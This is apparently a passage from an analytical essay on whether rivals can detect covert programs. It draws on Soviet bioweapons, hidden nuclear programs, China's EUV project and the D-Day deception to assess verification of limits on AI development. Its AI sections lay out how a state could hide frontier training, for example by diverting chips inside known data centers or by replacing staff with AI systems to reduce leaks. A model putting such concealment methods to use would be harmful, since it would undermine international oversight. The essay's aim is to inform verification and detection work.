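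In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the case to specialists in the United States. They reported 96 patients, of whom 79 had caught the disease from eating meat and 64 had died. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been trying to get independent scientists into the city, attended with several colleagues. They thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reconstructed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk without the hospital records. As they describe in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they started with a list of 68 dead whose families had received compensation. They checked it against gravestones and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and asked relatives where the victims had lived and worked.

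They then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow zone about 4 km long that ran south from Compound 19. Five of the sixty neither lived nor regularly worked in that part of the city, but had been attending a reserve training course that began on Monday 2 April at an army base inside the zone. The villages where animals had died lay on the same line, up to 50 km farther out.

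Weather records from the local airport showed that the wind blew along that line for most of 2 April but seldom again that month. From this, Meselson and his colleagues concluded that spores had escaped into the air from Compound 19 that day. The dead sheep that had made the meat story believable had been downwind of the same leak. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a recent review, attributes the leak to a clogged exhaust filter that workers removed and did not replace.

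Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the infection. But the head of the committee he had set up to oversee biological disarmament then expressed doubt that it came from the laboratory.

American suspicions about the anthrax at Sverdlovsk proved correct, but an outsider in the 1980s had reason to hesitate before accepting them. The Reagan administration had also wrongly accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of spraying a toxin known as "yellow rain". Meselson, who at first found the Soviet story about Sverdlovsk plausible, helped to show that the yellow rain samples were bee droppings full of pollen.

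The outbreak drew attention to one military laboratory but revealed little about the network of civilian institutes. Western governments learned about the institutes from people who had run them. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. They revealed a program far larger than Western governments had known about.

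*The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) reports that even after the program was exposed, Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had succeeded in his attempt to close it down. A government that has long hidden a weapons program behind civilian research will find it hard to prove that the research is now only civilian.

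### How outsiders found other programs

Nuclear programs leave more physical evidence than biological ones, though how much depends on the method. The U.S. National Academies study *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* compares two ways of making enough material for about ten bombs a year. A reactor that makes plutonium would give off about 250 MW of heat, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. A plant that enriches uranium with centrifuges would use only about 0.3 MW of power and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws at least 100 MW, which is much closer to the reactor's heat output than to the centrifuge plant's power use, equivalent to that of about 300 H100s.

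The table sets six hidden programs side by side. Dates of first suspicion are approximate, since intelligence agencies seldom publish them.

| Program | Began | First suspicion | Confirmation | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Early 1970s | By 1980 | 1989–92 | Defectors |
| South African nuclear weapons | 1970s | 1977 | 1993 | Satellite photographs of a test site, then the government's own announcement |
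| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982 | Late 1980s | 1991 | A defector, satellite photographs and postwar inspections |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | About 2005 | 2007 | Photographs taken inside the building |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | By 2002 | 2003 | An exile group, satellite photographs and inspectors |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow | About 2006 | About 2007 | 2009 | Western intelligence, then Iran's own declaration |

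Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. It relied mainly on calutrons, large electromagnetic separators that the United States had built for the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as inefficient. Western agencies were watching for centrifuge parts and missed the calutrons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the research center where Iraq was developing them, but saw only the buildings Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War a defector described the project, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks hauling the equipment away.

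The National Academies consider it highly unlikely that a state able to get centrifuges would choose electromagnetic enrichment for a secret program, because electromagnetic plants are inefficient and release more traces. That is a sensible judgment about the average case, but Iraq's electromagnetic program shows the risk of searching only for the method an expert would choose. Analysts who look only for rows of the newest chips could similarly miss an AI program that uses older or weaker ones.

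Syria partly succeeded in hiding a nuclear reactor. The National Academies call plutonium production practically impossible to conceal, mainly because of the heat, but Syria had not yet switched its reactor on. Extra walls and a false roof disguised the building's outline. American analysts had found it in satellite photographs by 2006 but could not tell what it was. In spring 2007 Israel showed American officials photographs taken inside, which its agents had reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer. Israel bombed the site that September. A finished data center without chips would be just as cold, so heat sensors are of little help until a hidden program is almost ready.

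An Iranian exile group publicly revealed Natanz in August 2002. Commercial satellite photographs soon supported the claim, and the head of the IAEA visited the plant in February 2003. Iran built Fordow inside a mountain, and American officials later said they had watched the site for several years before they were confident of its purpose. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009, a few days before the American, British and French leaders made it public, probably because it had learned that they knew about the site.

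### Insiders, and the programs nobody found

In most of these cases, outsiders suspected something well before they could prove it. The gap was about ten years for Soviet biological weapons and 16 for South Africa's bombs, but only two or so for Syria and Fordow. For a state that wants to stop a rival's AI program, suspicion may be enough to justify closer surveillance, but allies will probably want proof before they support sanctions or an attack. If the program needed only two years to reach its goal, proof might come too late.

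Proof often came from insiders. Satellites found the Syrian building, but photographs taken inside it showed what it was. The National Academies regard human sources as the surest way to locate a hidden stockpile, and as even more useful for finding hidden production, because production needs more people. South Africa's weapons program employed about 1,000 people in total, with never more than 300 at once, and a leak by any of them might have exposed it.

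It took an announcement by South Africa's president, after his government had dismantled all six bombs, to reveal the program. This suggests that such leaks are less reliable than the numbers imply. Biopreparat is an even stronger example. Alibek later put its staff at more than 30,000, which comes to about 450,000 person-years of work over the 15 years before the first senior defector reached the West. Many of those people did not know what the work was for, and those who did lived in a country that few could leave. A government that lets its AI researchers travel and change jobs should expect a secret program to be exposed much sooner.

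The table also makes suspicion look more reliable than it is, because it includes only programs that turned out to exist. It omits the yellow rain affair and the weapons the United States expected to find in Iraq in 2003.

The table also omits programs that nobody has discovered, so any average taken from it will be too low. Suppose 100 states each started a secret program ten years ago, and each program had a 10 percent chance of exposure every year. The average program would stay hidden for ten years. But by now outsiders would have found only about 65 of them, after an average of less than five years, and the other 35 or so would be missing from any table.

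The same effect could explain why the newer programs in the table seem to have come to light faster. If a program that began in 2006 stays hidden for 30 years, it won't be discovered until 2036. Better satellites and stricter inspections probably also helped, and Iran was under close watch after 2002.

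## Hiding research, staff and unreleased models

Developing a new way to train AI models may take only a few researchers and some chips, whereas Syria needed a building for its reactor and Iran needed tunnels for its centrifuges. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that AI research "appears more difficult to detect" than past weapons programs. Chips and data centers are the only research inputs with much of a physical footprint, and research uses relatively few of them. A state's own staff are probably more likely than satellites to expose hidden research.

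### Secret work in a known data center

A state can train a secret model in a commercial data center instead of building a secret one. A commercial site uses the same chips, power lines and cooling equipment whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so its exterior doesn't show which it is doing. Its commercial work also provides a cover story that is mostly true, since most of the chips serve customers.

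Suppose a site has a million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than xAI's Colossus 2, and the operator takes a tenth of them for a secret project. Those 100,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The site's power use would hardly change, because the chips were already busy. Customers might notice slower service, but a surge in demand would also cause that.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes the secret use of known data centers from the existence of unknown ones. Inspectors who had found every data center in a country would still have to determine what each one was computing. They could use devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or they could measure power use with sensors and check whether the operator's declared work adds up to the expected total. Most of these devices require more research, and inspectors could use them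 only with the state's consent.

A rival learns much less without consent. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of each other's computations. Satellites and spies can show the broad features of a program, such as how much a state is investing in chips and power. Harack and colleagues think that nobody could verify rules about data center computations today, but that five years of serious effort could probably make it possible.

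The operator can't hide a diversion from everybody. Engineers assign chips to jobs and replace failed chips, and some of them would see that a large part of the site was doing secret work for a customer they couldn't identify. They might not find this strange, because cloud companies often keep their clients' work confidential and some of those clients are intelligence agencies.

### Research on a single server

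Researchers need far fewer chips to try out an idea than to train a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 operations in total. Eight H100s fit in one server, which could perform that many operations in less than four days. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

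The figure may be too low for the most valuable secrets. The study was possible because Meta and DeepSeek published their methods, and the methods that companies keep secret may have taken more compute to develop. Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. According to the same paper, several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales, so nobody can judge them on a single server. A secret group could collect promising ideas almost invisibly, but it would need a larger cluster to find out which of them mattered. It might run those tests in a commercial data center, among thousands of ordinary jobs.

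Researchers are easier to count than their experiments. The paper estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development. An intelligence agency could keep a list that long, and might notice if dozens of people on it left their jobs within a few months and stopped replying to their friends.

Once AI systems can do researchers' work, a secret project will need only compute. It can run copies of an AI system instead of recruiting people whose former colleagues might wonder where they had gone.

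### What the companies knew first

A developer can know what its best model is capable of long before anyone else does. On 5 October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented a faster method for deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Decades of work had barely improved on it, and a branch of computer science rested on the assumption that nobody could lower the exponent. The new method lowers it to 1.9992, which makes almost no practical difference but refutes the assumption.

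The algorithm came from an unreleased model at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credited "an internal research Claude model" with refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another standard assumption, about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. Outsiders could see how strong Anthropic's internal models were because the company published these results. A government that wanted to hide such a model could have withheld the proofs.

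The gap between the unreleased model and the public ones was smaller than the first result suggests. One of the two computer scientists who wrote up that result later gave the problem to two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, along with a student's unpublished 2023 notes on a similar approach and some older papers. Each model reached the essential result after two prompts and roughly an hour. Without the notes, each failed in all three attempts. The public models could solve the problem once they were given a lead, and the unreleased model seems to have solved it without one. The experiment was small, with one successful run per model, but it suggests that a rival who tested only the public models would have got a fair idea of Anthropic's capabilities while still underestimating them.

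A secret result may also not stay exclusive for long. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, the same day as Anthropic. One company may have hurried after hearing about the other, but both already had models that could refute the hypothesis. If Anthropic had kept quiet, it would have kept its model secret but lost credit for the theorem. A country further behind than OpenAI would have taken longer to catch up.

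### OpenAI opens its records

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published a record of pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). AI companies usually keep such records private. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure its success by the loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. Pachocki acknowledged that publication gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

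METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). If the loss is a natural logarithm, as it normally is, the probability that a typical OpenAI model gives to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and has risen by about 17 percent a year since.

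OpenAI could have seen this bend for months before outsiders had the numbers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the fact that one of the closed laboratories had "finally" released evidence on the question. But how much of the news was secret is debatable. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information largely explains the jump. Many people in the industry knew that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

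That explanation is plausible, but gw offered it after seeing the curve. David Jeremiah gave a similar warning about the photographs of Pokhran, which were much easier to interpret once everybody knew about the tests. Well-informed people do seem to have underestimated the companies. METR published a separate assessment of Anthropic in early November, and in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that, taken at face value, it showed AI speeding up AI research much more than he had realised or expected. Davidson studies this subject closely, and unlike a foreign government, he had no reason to fear that the companies were deceiving him.

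Even a rival who stole the loss record could misjudge the finished models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise notes that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in reply to OpenAI's.

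Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact of how it was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely, but possible because OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. The chart also includes an internal model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's best public model. OpenAI disclosed that this model exists and how well it predicts text, but a rival can't tell from this what the model can do.

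### Spies and a telling silence

The United States kept the Manhattan Project, its effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, largely secret from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most did not know what they were making, because General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, allowed workers to know only what their own jobs required. In August 1945, Britain was holding ten German nuclear scientists at a country house, Farm Hall, and secretly recording their conversations. When they heard that an atomic bomb had been dropped on Hiroshima, several at first refused to believe it.

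The Soviet Union had sympathisers inside Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, had volunteered to spy in 1941. Theodore Hall, one of the youngest scientists there, approached Soviet officials in 1944. Neither knew about the other. In June 1945 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, although the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

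Groves's rules worked on the great majority of the staff, but a few people had to understand the whole design, and they were enough to give it away. An AI company has the same problem. Many engineers may know only their part of a training run, but some researchers have to know how the parts fit together, and they can describe much of it in a conversation. A thief could also take the model itself, since a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would fit on a portable drive.

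Secrecy did help the United States in one episode that resembles hiding an algorithm. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that pure graphite would work in a reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the figure. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a discouraging result from graphite that apparently contained impurities, and the German program relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Not having Fermi's one number may have led the Germans to the wrong choice, but historians disagree about how much it mattered, since some German scientists suspected the impurities and the army also considered the cost.

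The same policy of withholding papers revealed the project to Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant. Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium can split spontaneously, and in early 1942 he visited the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he saw that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

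Flerov's letter probably did less to start the Soviet program than reports from spies, who had told Moscow about British bomb research the previous autumn. But he correctly inferred from journals in a library that the Americans were working on a bomb, because they had abruptly stopped publishing research on fission.

A rival could look for the same sign in AI research. The International Atomic Energy Agency already analyses open scientific literature for signs of nuclear work, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests doing the same for AI. This would work poorly on American companies such as OpenAI, which stopped publishing most of their training methods years ago, so their continued silence would reveal nothing. A sudden silence from Chinese laboratories that had been publishing their methods would be more telling. The Chinese government could avoid that silence by letting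 them keep publishing work of little value, as long as the drop in quality wasn't too obvious.

### China's secret chipmaking machine

China has recently tried to hide a large research project with many of the precautions that Groves used. The project aims to copy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes and export controls have kept out of China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early in 2025.

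Former ASML engineers built China's prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in a secure compound. One veteran engineer was given an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, and inside he recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases. Nobody outside was supposed to know what they were building, or even that they were there. Huawei, which coordinates much of the wider chip effort, keeps its semiconductor teams isolated from one another. Their members often sleep on site during the working week, and those with the most sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones. The effort sometimes buys parts through intermediary companies to hide the real buyer.

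Reuters learned all this from anonymous sources familiar with the project. Some evidence was already public. A team led by a former head of light source technology at ASML filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a research institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography specialists. This showed that China was trying hard, which it had never denied, but not how far it had got. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

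The prototype therefore stayed out of the press for less than a year, although the drive to recruit foreign-trained specialists began in 2019. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known about the prototype sooner. The sources described a crude machine that had not yet produced a working chip, and thought 2030 more realistic than the official target of 2028. These unflattering details make it less likely, though still possible, that the sources spoke on the government's behalf to persuade Washington to give up on export controls.

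China's EUV project involved thousands of engineers and a prototype that filled almost an entire factory floor, yet outsiders still needed insiders to tell them it existed. A secret AI research group could employ far fewer people and would have less to hide physically. If the EUV project succeeds, China will also have a better chance of producing advanced chips that foreign investigators cannot count.

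### Supercomputers missing from the list

China has also stopped publishing information that it used to advertise. The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, using results their owners submit. China's Sunway TaihuLight held first place from June 2016 until June 2018. According to specialists who followed the Chinese program, by 2021 China had two machines, a new Sunway system and Tianhe-3, that could exceed 10^18 operations a second. China did not submit results for either. In 2022 the American machine Frontier took first place and became the first on the list to exceed that speed.

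The usual explanation is that China wanted to avoid further sanctions. The United States had restricted exports to several Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2019 and to seven more in April 2021, and a Chinese machine at the top of the list would have prompted questions about where its parts came from. This choice would fit Green and Long's criteria, since the ranking would have brought China some prestige but risked its access to equipment it still needed.

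China only partly hid the machines. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a simulation on the new Sunway system. The team reported in its paper that it had used about 42 million processor cores, enough detail for outsiders to estimate the machine's power. The scientists wanted recognition and could hardly get it without describing the computer.

An analyst can infer little about AI from the missing entries. The ranking is based on a test of high-precision arithmetic, whereas most AI training uses less precise numbers. Many of the largest American AI clusters have never appeared on the list either, because their owners don't need the publicity and would rather use the chips for their own work than for running the test. Absence from the list is therefore not enough to show concealment.

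### American leaks and Chinese control

American AI companies leak information when employees change jobs and talk, when executives describe upcoming models to attract customers and investors, and when employees steal it. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and software while he was secretly working with two Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in 2026. The US government could put a project under military secrecy, as it did in the 1940s, but it would have to recruit from companies whose staff are used to talking about their work.

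The Chinese government can impose much tighter control. It can tell researchers where to live and stop them from travelling. According to press reports in early 2025, some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. The government can also punish leaks severely, and China has no independent newspaper to print them. But it cannot control the whole industry as tightly as a single compound. Chinese AI companies compete for customers and recruits, and several publish their methods and give their models away. If the government moved their best researchers into a secret project, foreign colleagues would probably notice who was missing.

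Whistleblowers could expose a covert project in either country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to detect one. It suggests cash rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It cites as a model an American program that offers financial whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is less confident, because the effectiveness of such programs depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are.

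To see how much both factors matter, suppose everyone on a secret project has the same small chance of revealing it each year, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that at least one person reveals it within five years.

| Chance that a given person reveals the project in a year | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
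| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 11% |

The bottom row is a rough figure for Biopreparat, which accumulated about 450,000 person-years of work before its first senior defector reached the West. The middle row may be closer to the EUV project. If 3,000 engineers worked on it for six years and two of them talked to Reuters, the rate was about one leaker per 9,000 person-years. Both estimates are crude, because Biopreparat's rests on a single defection and "thousands of engineers" could mean many more than 3,000. Real leaks are also not independent, since people who are unhappy with a project often confide in each other.

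A modern government would struggle to match the Soviet figure, because many of the EUV engineers had spent years in the Netherlands and AI researchers are at least as international.

Automation could do more than stricter rules to help a government hide a project. At the middle rate, a project that replaced 900 of its 1,000 people with AI systems would cut its chance of exposure over five years from 39 percent to 5 percent. It could also choose the remaining 100 for their loyalty. Rivals would then have to rely mostly on finding the chips, which could be in a commercial data center they already knew about.

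## How the Allies misled Germany before D-Day

By spring 1944, about a million and a half American soldiers were in Britain, and Europeans widely expected an invasion across the Channel. An operation that large could not stay secret just because the people in it kept quiet, as a small project can. The Allies could hide only the place and the date. After their troops landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944 (D-Day), they could still hide whether a bigger landing would follow, and Operation Fortitude exploited that uncertainty. Fortitude is probably the most admired deception of the twentieth century, but historians disagree about how much it achieved.

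### The belief and the action

Fortitude was part of a larger plan called Bodyguard, named after Winston Churchill's remark that in wartime truth needs a bodyguard of lies. According to Daniel and colleagues, one of Bodyguard's main aims was to stop Germany from moving troops to the Channel coast from the rest of Europe. The planners invented threats to Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Some were more convincing than others, but Hitler kept forces in Norway and the Balkans that his generals needed in France.

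British deception officers had learned to decide first what they wanted an enemy to do. Early in 1941 Dudley Clarke, who ran deception in the Middle East, led the Italians to expect an attack on British Somaliland. He hoped they would reinforce it and so weaken Eritrea, where the real attack was coming. The Italians believed the story but withdrew from Somaliland instead, which freed troops for Eritrea.

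The planners of Fortitude's southern half wanted the Germans to believe that the main landing would come at the Pas de Calais, the part of France closest to England, so that Germany would keep its Fifteenth Army there instead of sending it to Normandy.

Most cover stories are useless once the operation they protect has begun. Nobody could believe that German troops were on the Soviet border for an exercise after they invaded on 22 June 1941. The Fortitude story remained believable after D-Day because it included a preliminary attack on Normandy before a larger one at Calais, so the real landing seemed to confirm it.

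Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, describes the D-Day plans as nested deceptions, so that the Germans could see through the outer one and still be surprised. He also explains that planners rarely need many false targets, because going from three plausible targets to nine at least triples the work and the number of dummies but makes the enemy only slightly more likely to guess wrong.

A similar deception had failed the year before. In Operation Cockade, the Allies pretended they would invade France in early September 1943. The German air force avoided the air battles the Allies had hoped to provoke, and German troops continued to leave France for the Eastern Front. German intelligence had concluded that the forces in Britain were too small to invade that summer. Daniel and colleagues report that the British had only 35 to 40 divisions available for a Channel crossing in 1944 and, having learned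 from Cockade, invented a force of twice that number.

### Patton's army group

The main feigned threat to Calais was the First United States Army Group (FUSAG), supposedly gathering in southeast England under General George Patton. Patton had led an army in Sicily, so he was a plausible choice. FUSAG was the name of a real headquarters, and most of the divisions supposedly assigned to it that spring were also real. They were due to go to Normandy after the first landings, and the planners lied mainly about their commander and destination. Notional divisions, which existed only in the story, became more important later. One deception expert of the time thought a good story should be 80 to 90 percent true.

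The planners supported the story in several ways. Signals units imitated the radio traffic of an army group in training. Soldiers built about 250 dummy landing craft from canvas and steel tubing in the harbours and rivers of eastern and southeastern England. Allied bombers attacked targets behind both coasts, mostly near Calais. On the night before the landings, aircraft dropped strips of metal foil that looked on German radar like fleets approaching other parts of the French coast.

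The dummy craft probably did little, because few German aircraft got close enough to photograph them. Roger Hesketh, who worked on Fortitude and wrote its official history, credited the deception's success mainly to controlled agents.

Britain also closed much of its coast to visitors in April 1944 and stopped most foreign diplomats from leaving the country or sending uncensored mail. A neutral ambassador who noticed where the real troops were gathering could no longer easily tell anyone abroad.

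### Garbo's message

MI5, Britain's security service, had caught the German spies in the country and made some of them work as double agents, who sent Germany whatever MI5 chose. The Germans relied heavily on these agents because they had few other sources. According to Daniel and colleagues, the Germans forgave the agents' serious mistakes, and the German officers who ran them had little reason to be suspicious because their pay depended on the agents' performance. Heuer (1981) recounts in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that the British once tried to discredit a double agent to make the others more believable, but the Germans refused to doubt him however blatantly he behaved.

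Both sides fell for this kind of deception even though they were skilled at it. German military intelligence controlled the Allied agents in the Netherlands for years and fooled the British in much the same way.

Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo, was the most important of the double agents. He had offered to spy for the Germans so that he could betray them. From London, he and an MI5 officer invented a network of 27 informants, and between January 1944 and D-Day they exchanged more than 500 radio messages with German intelligence in Madrid. Most of his reports contained only fragments, such as a division's badge seen in a particular town, so German analysts had to work out the invasion plan for themselves. *Piercing the Veil of Darkness* (Regens and Vandepeer, 2023) quotes the historian Charles Cruickshank, who compared the perfect deception to a jigsaw puzzle,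 which the enemy trusts because he put it together himself.

In the early hours of 6 June, Garbo tried to warn his German controllers in Madrid that the invasion fleet had sailed. General Eisenhower, the Allied commander, had approved the warning because it would come too late to help the Germans. The controllers did not answer for hours, so the warning reached them even later than planned, and Garbo could complain that he had been right and nobody had listened.

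He used this credibility three days later, in a message that he began shortly after midnight on 9 June and took about two hours to send. He listed divisions still in southeast England and concluded that the Normandy landing was a diversion, meant to draw in German reserves before a decisive attack elsewhere, probably at the Pas de Calais. A real spy who transmitted for so long would have risked being located, but the Germans do not seem to have found this suspicious. When the message reached the high command, an intelligence officer noted on it that it confirmed what they already thought.

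### Reading the German reaction

British codebreakers were reading secret German messages, so the planners knew that the deception was working. Ultra, the intelligence from these messages, often showed what Madrid had told Berlin and how German commanders interpreted it. John Bevan, who directed British deception from London, gave Ultra full credit for making the more complicated stories possible. The Germans also revealed their worries through the questions they sent their agents.

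Japanese messages helped too. On 1 June the Allies decrypted a report from Hiroshi Oshima, Japan's ambassador in Berlin, about a recent talk with Hitler. Hitler believed the Allies had about 80 divisions in Britain. He expected diversionary attacks in several places, including Normandy or Brittany, followed by the main attack across the Strait of Dover.

German army intelligence gave a similar figure of 79 divisions, when the real number was around 50. Some historians suspect that Alexis von Roenne, who headed the branch responsible, knowingly exaggerated. He opposed the Nazis, who executed him that October. If he did exaggerate, the Allies were less responsible for the error than they thought.

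The Germans' overestimate of Allied strength made the D-Day landing look like a smaller part of the invasion than it was. The Allies landed about eight divisions that day, including paratroops. This was about a fifth of the force they could send across the Channel, but only a tenth of the 79 divisions the Germans thought the Allies had. A German commander could reasonably conclude that most of the invasion was still to come.

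The Allies expected the deception to collapse soon after the size of the Normandy landing became clear, but feedback showed that the Germans were still waiting for a second invasion, so the planners kept the threat going for nearly two months. As real divisions from FUSAG and its commander, Patton, appeared in Normandy, the double agents told the Germans that the fighting had gone worse than expected and that Eisenhower had taken troops from FUSAG and was replacing them with new divisions. Many of these new divisions were fictitious. The planners also gave FUSAG a new commander, Lesley McNair. American bombs killed McNair by mistake in Normandy on 25 July, and the planners had to find another commander.

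Eisenhower also wanted the restrictions on diplomats to continue after D-Day, because lifting them would have suggested that the Allies had no further landing to hide.

### Which divisions stayed away

The table shows what happened to some of the German forces that might have fought in Normandy in the first days. Some dates are approximate.

| Force | Position on D-Day | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd Panzer Division | Near Amiens | Fighting in Normandy by 13 June |
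| 1st SS Panzer Division | Belgium | Ordered to Normandy, stopped on 10 June, left about a week later |
| 116th Panzer Division | North of the Seine | Held there until about 20 July |
| 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions | Eastern Front | Ordered west about 12 June, fighting in Normandy by the end of the month |
| Most of the Fifteenth Army's infantry | Coast north of the Seine | Held there until late July or August |

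The order that stopped the 1st SS Panzer Division came about a day after Garbo's message. After the war, British interrogators showed the message to Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, head of the German high command, who said he was 99 percent certain that it explained the change of plan. However, he was recalling one of many reports from a hectic week, and other agents had sent similar warnings.

Some historians doubt that Fortitude decided where the Germans put their forces. Craig Bickell, in a 2000 article on Fortitude South, and Mary Kathryn Barbier, in her 2007 book *D-Day Deception*, argue that its influence has been exaggerated. The Germans had good reasons of their own to expect an attack at Calais. Calais offered the shortest crossing, the best air cover and the most direct route to Germany's industrial centre. The Germans were also building launch sites nearby for flying bombs aimed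 at London. In a directive of 3 November 1943, months before the Allies approved the Fortitude plan, Hitler predicted that the decisive battle would take place near those sites.

The Fifteenth Army could not have reached Normandy quickly in any case, because many of its infantry divisions had little transport and Allied bombers had destroyed the bridges over the lower Seine. The Germans had also reinforced Normandy that spring. Daniel and colleagues place the effect of Fortitude South just before D-Day about three-quarters of the way from confusing the Germans to completely misleading them.

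These arguments are strong for the period before D-Day but weaker for the weeks afterwards, when the Germans could see a large army in Normandy and still held back forces at Calais. To do that, they had to believe that the Allies had another large army in England, which they could not have inferred from geography. Double agents and false radio traffic convinced them of it. Hitler even brought two armoured divisions from the Eastern Front, where they were badly needed, while the 116th Panzer Division stayed north of the Seine. Fortitude therefore probably had its greatest effect in June and early July.

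It is much harder to say whether the landing would have failed without the deception. Hesketh avoided claiming too much, and recalled Aesop's fable of the fly that sat on a chariot's axle and thought it was raising the dust.

### Why the evidence seemed to fit

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, used experiments in psychology to explain why such deceptions work. In an essay for Daniel and colleagues, he describes an experiment in which people briefly saw playing cards, a few of which had the wrong colour, such as red spades. They recognised the normal cards faster and more accurately. Once they knew about the trick cards, they got better at identifying them, but never did so as well as with the normal ones.

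In another experiment, people watched blurred pictures of ordinary things, such as a fire hydrant, come slowly into focus. Those who started with a very blurred picture needed it to become clearer before they could recognise it than those who started with a less blurred one. They had apparently guessed wrong early on and then fitted what they saw to that guess. The longer they looked at the blurred picture, the harder it was to correct the guess.

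Heuer thinks intelligence analysts are in a similar position, because they start when the evidence is poor and then receive more in small pieces. No single piece may be enough to change their minds, and they seldom have time to reconsider all the evidence together. The Germans had expected an attack at Calais since 1943, and each report about Patton's army fitted that expectation.

Being alert to deception may not help either, because an analyst who suspects a trick can use the suspicion to dismiss evidence that does not fit what they already believe. In June 1944 the German high command suspected that one of the two landings was a trick, but mistook the real landing for the trick.

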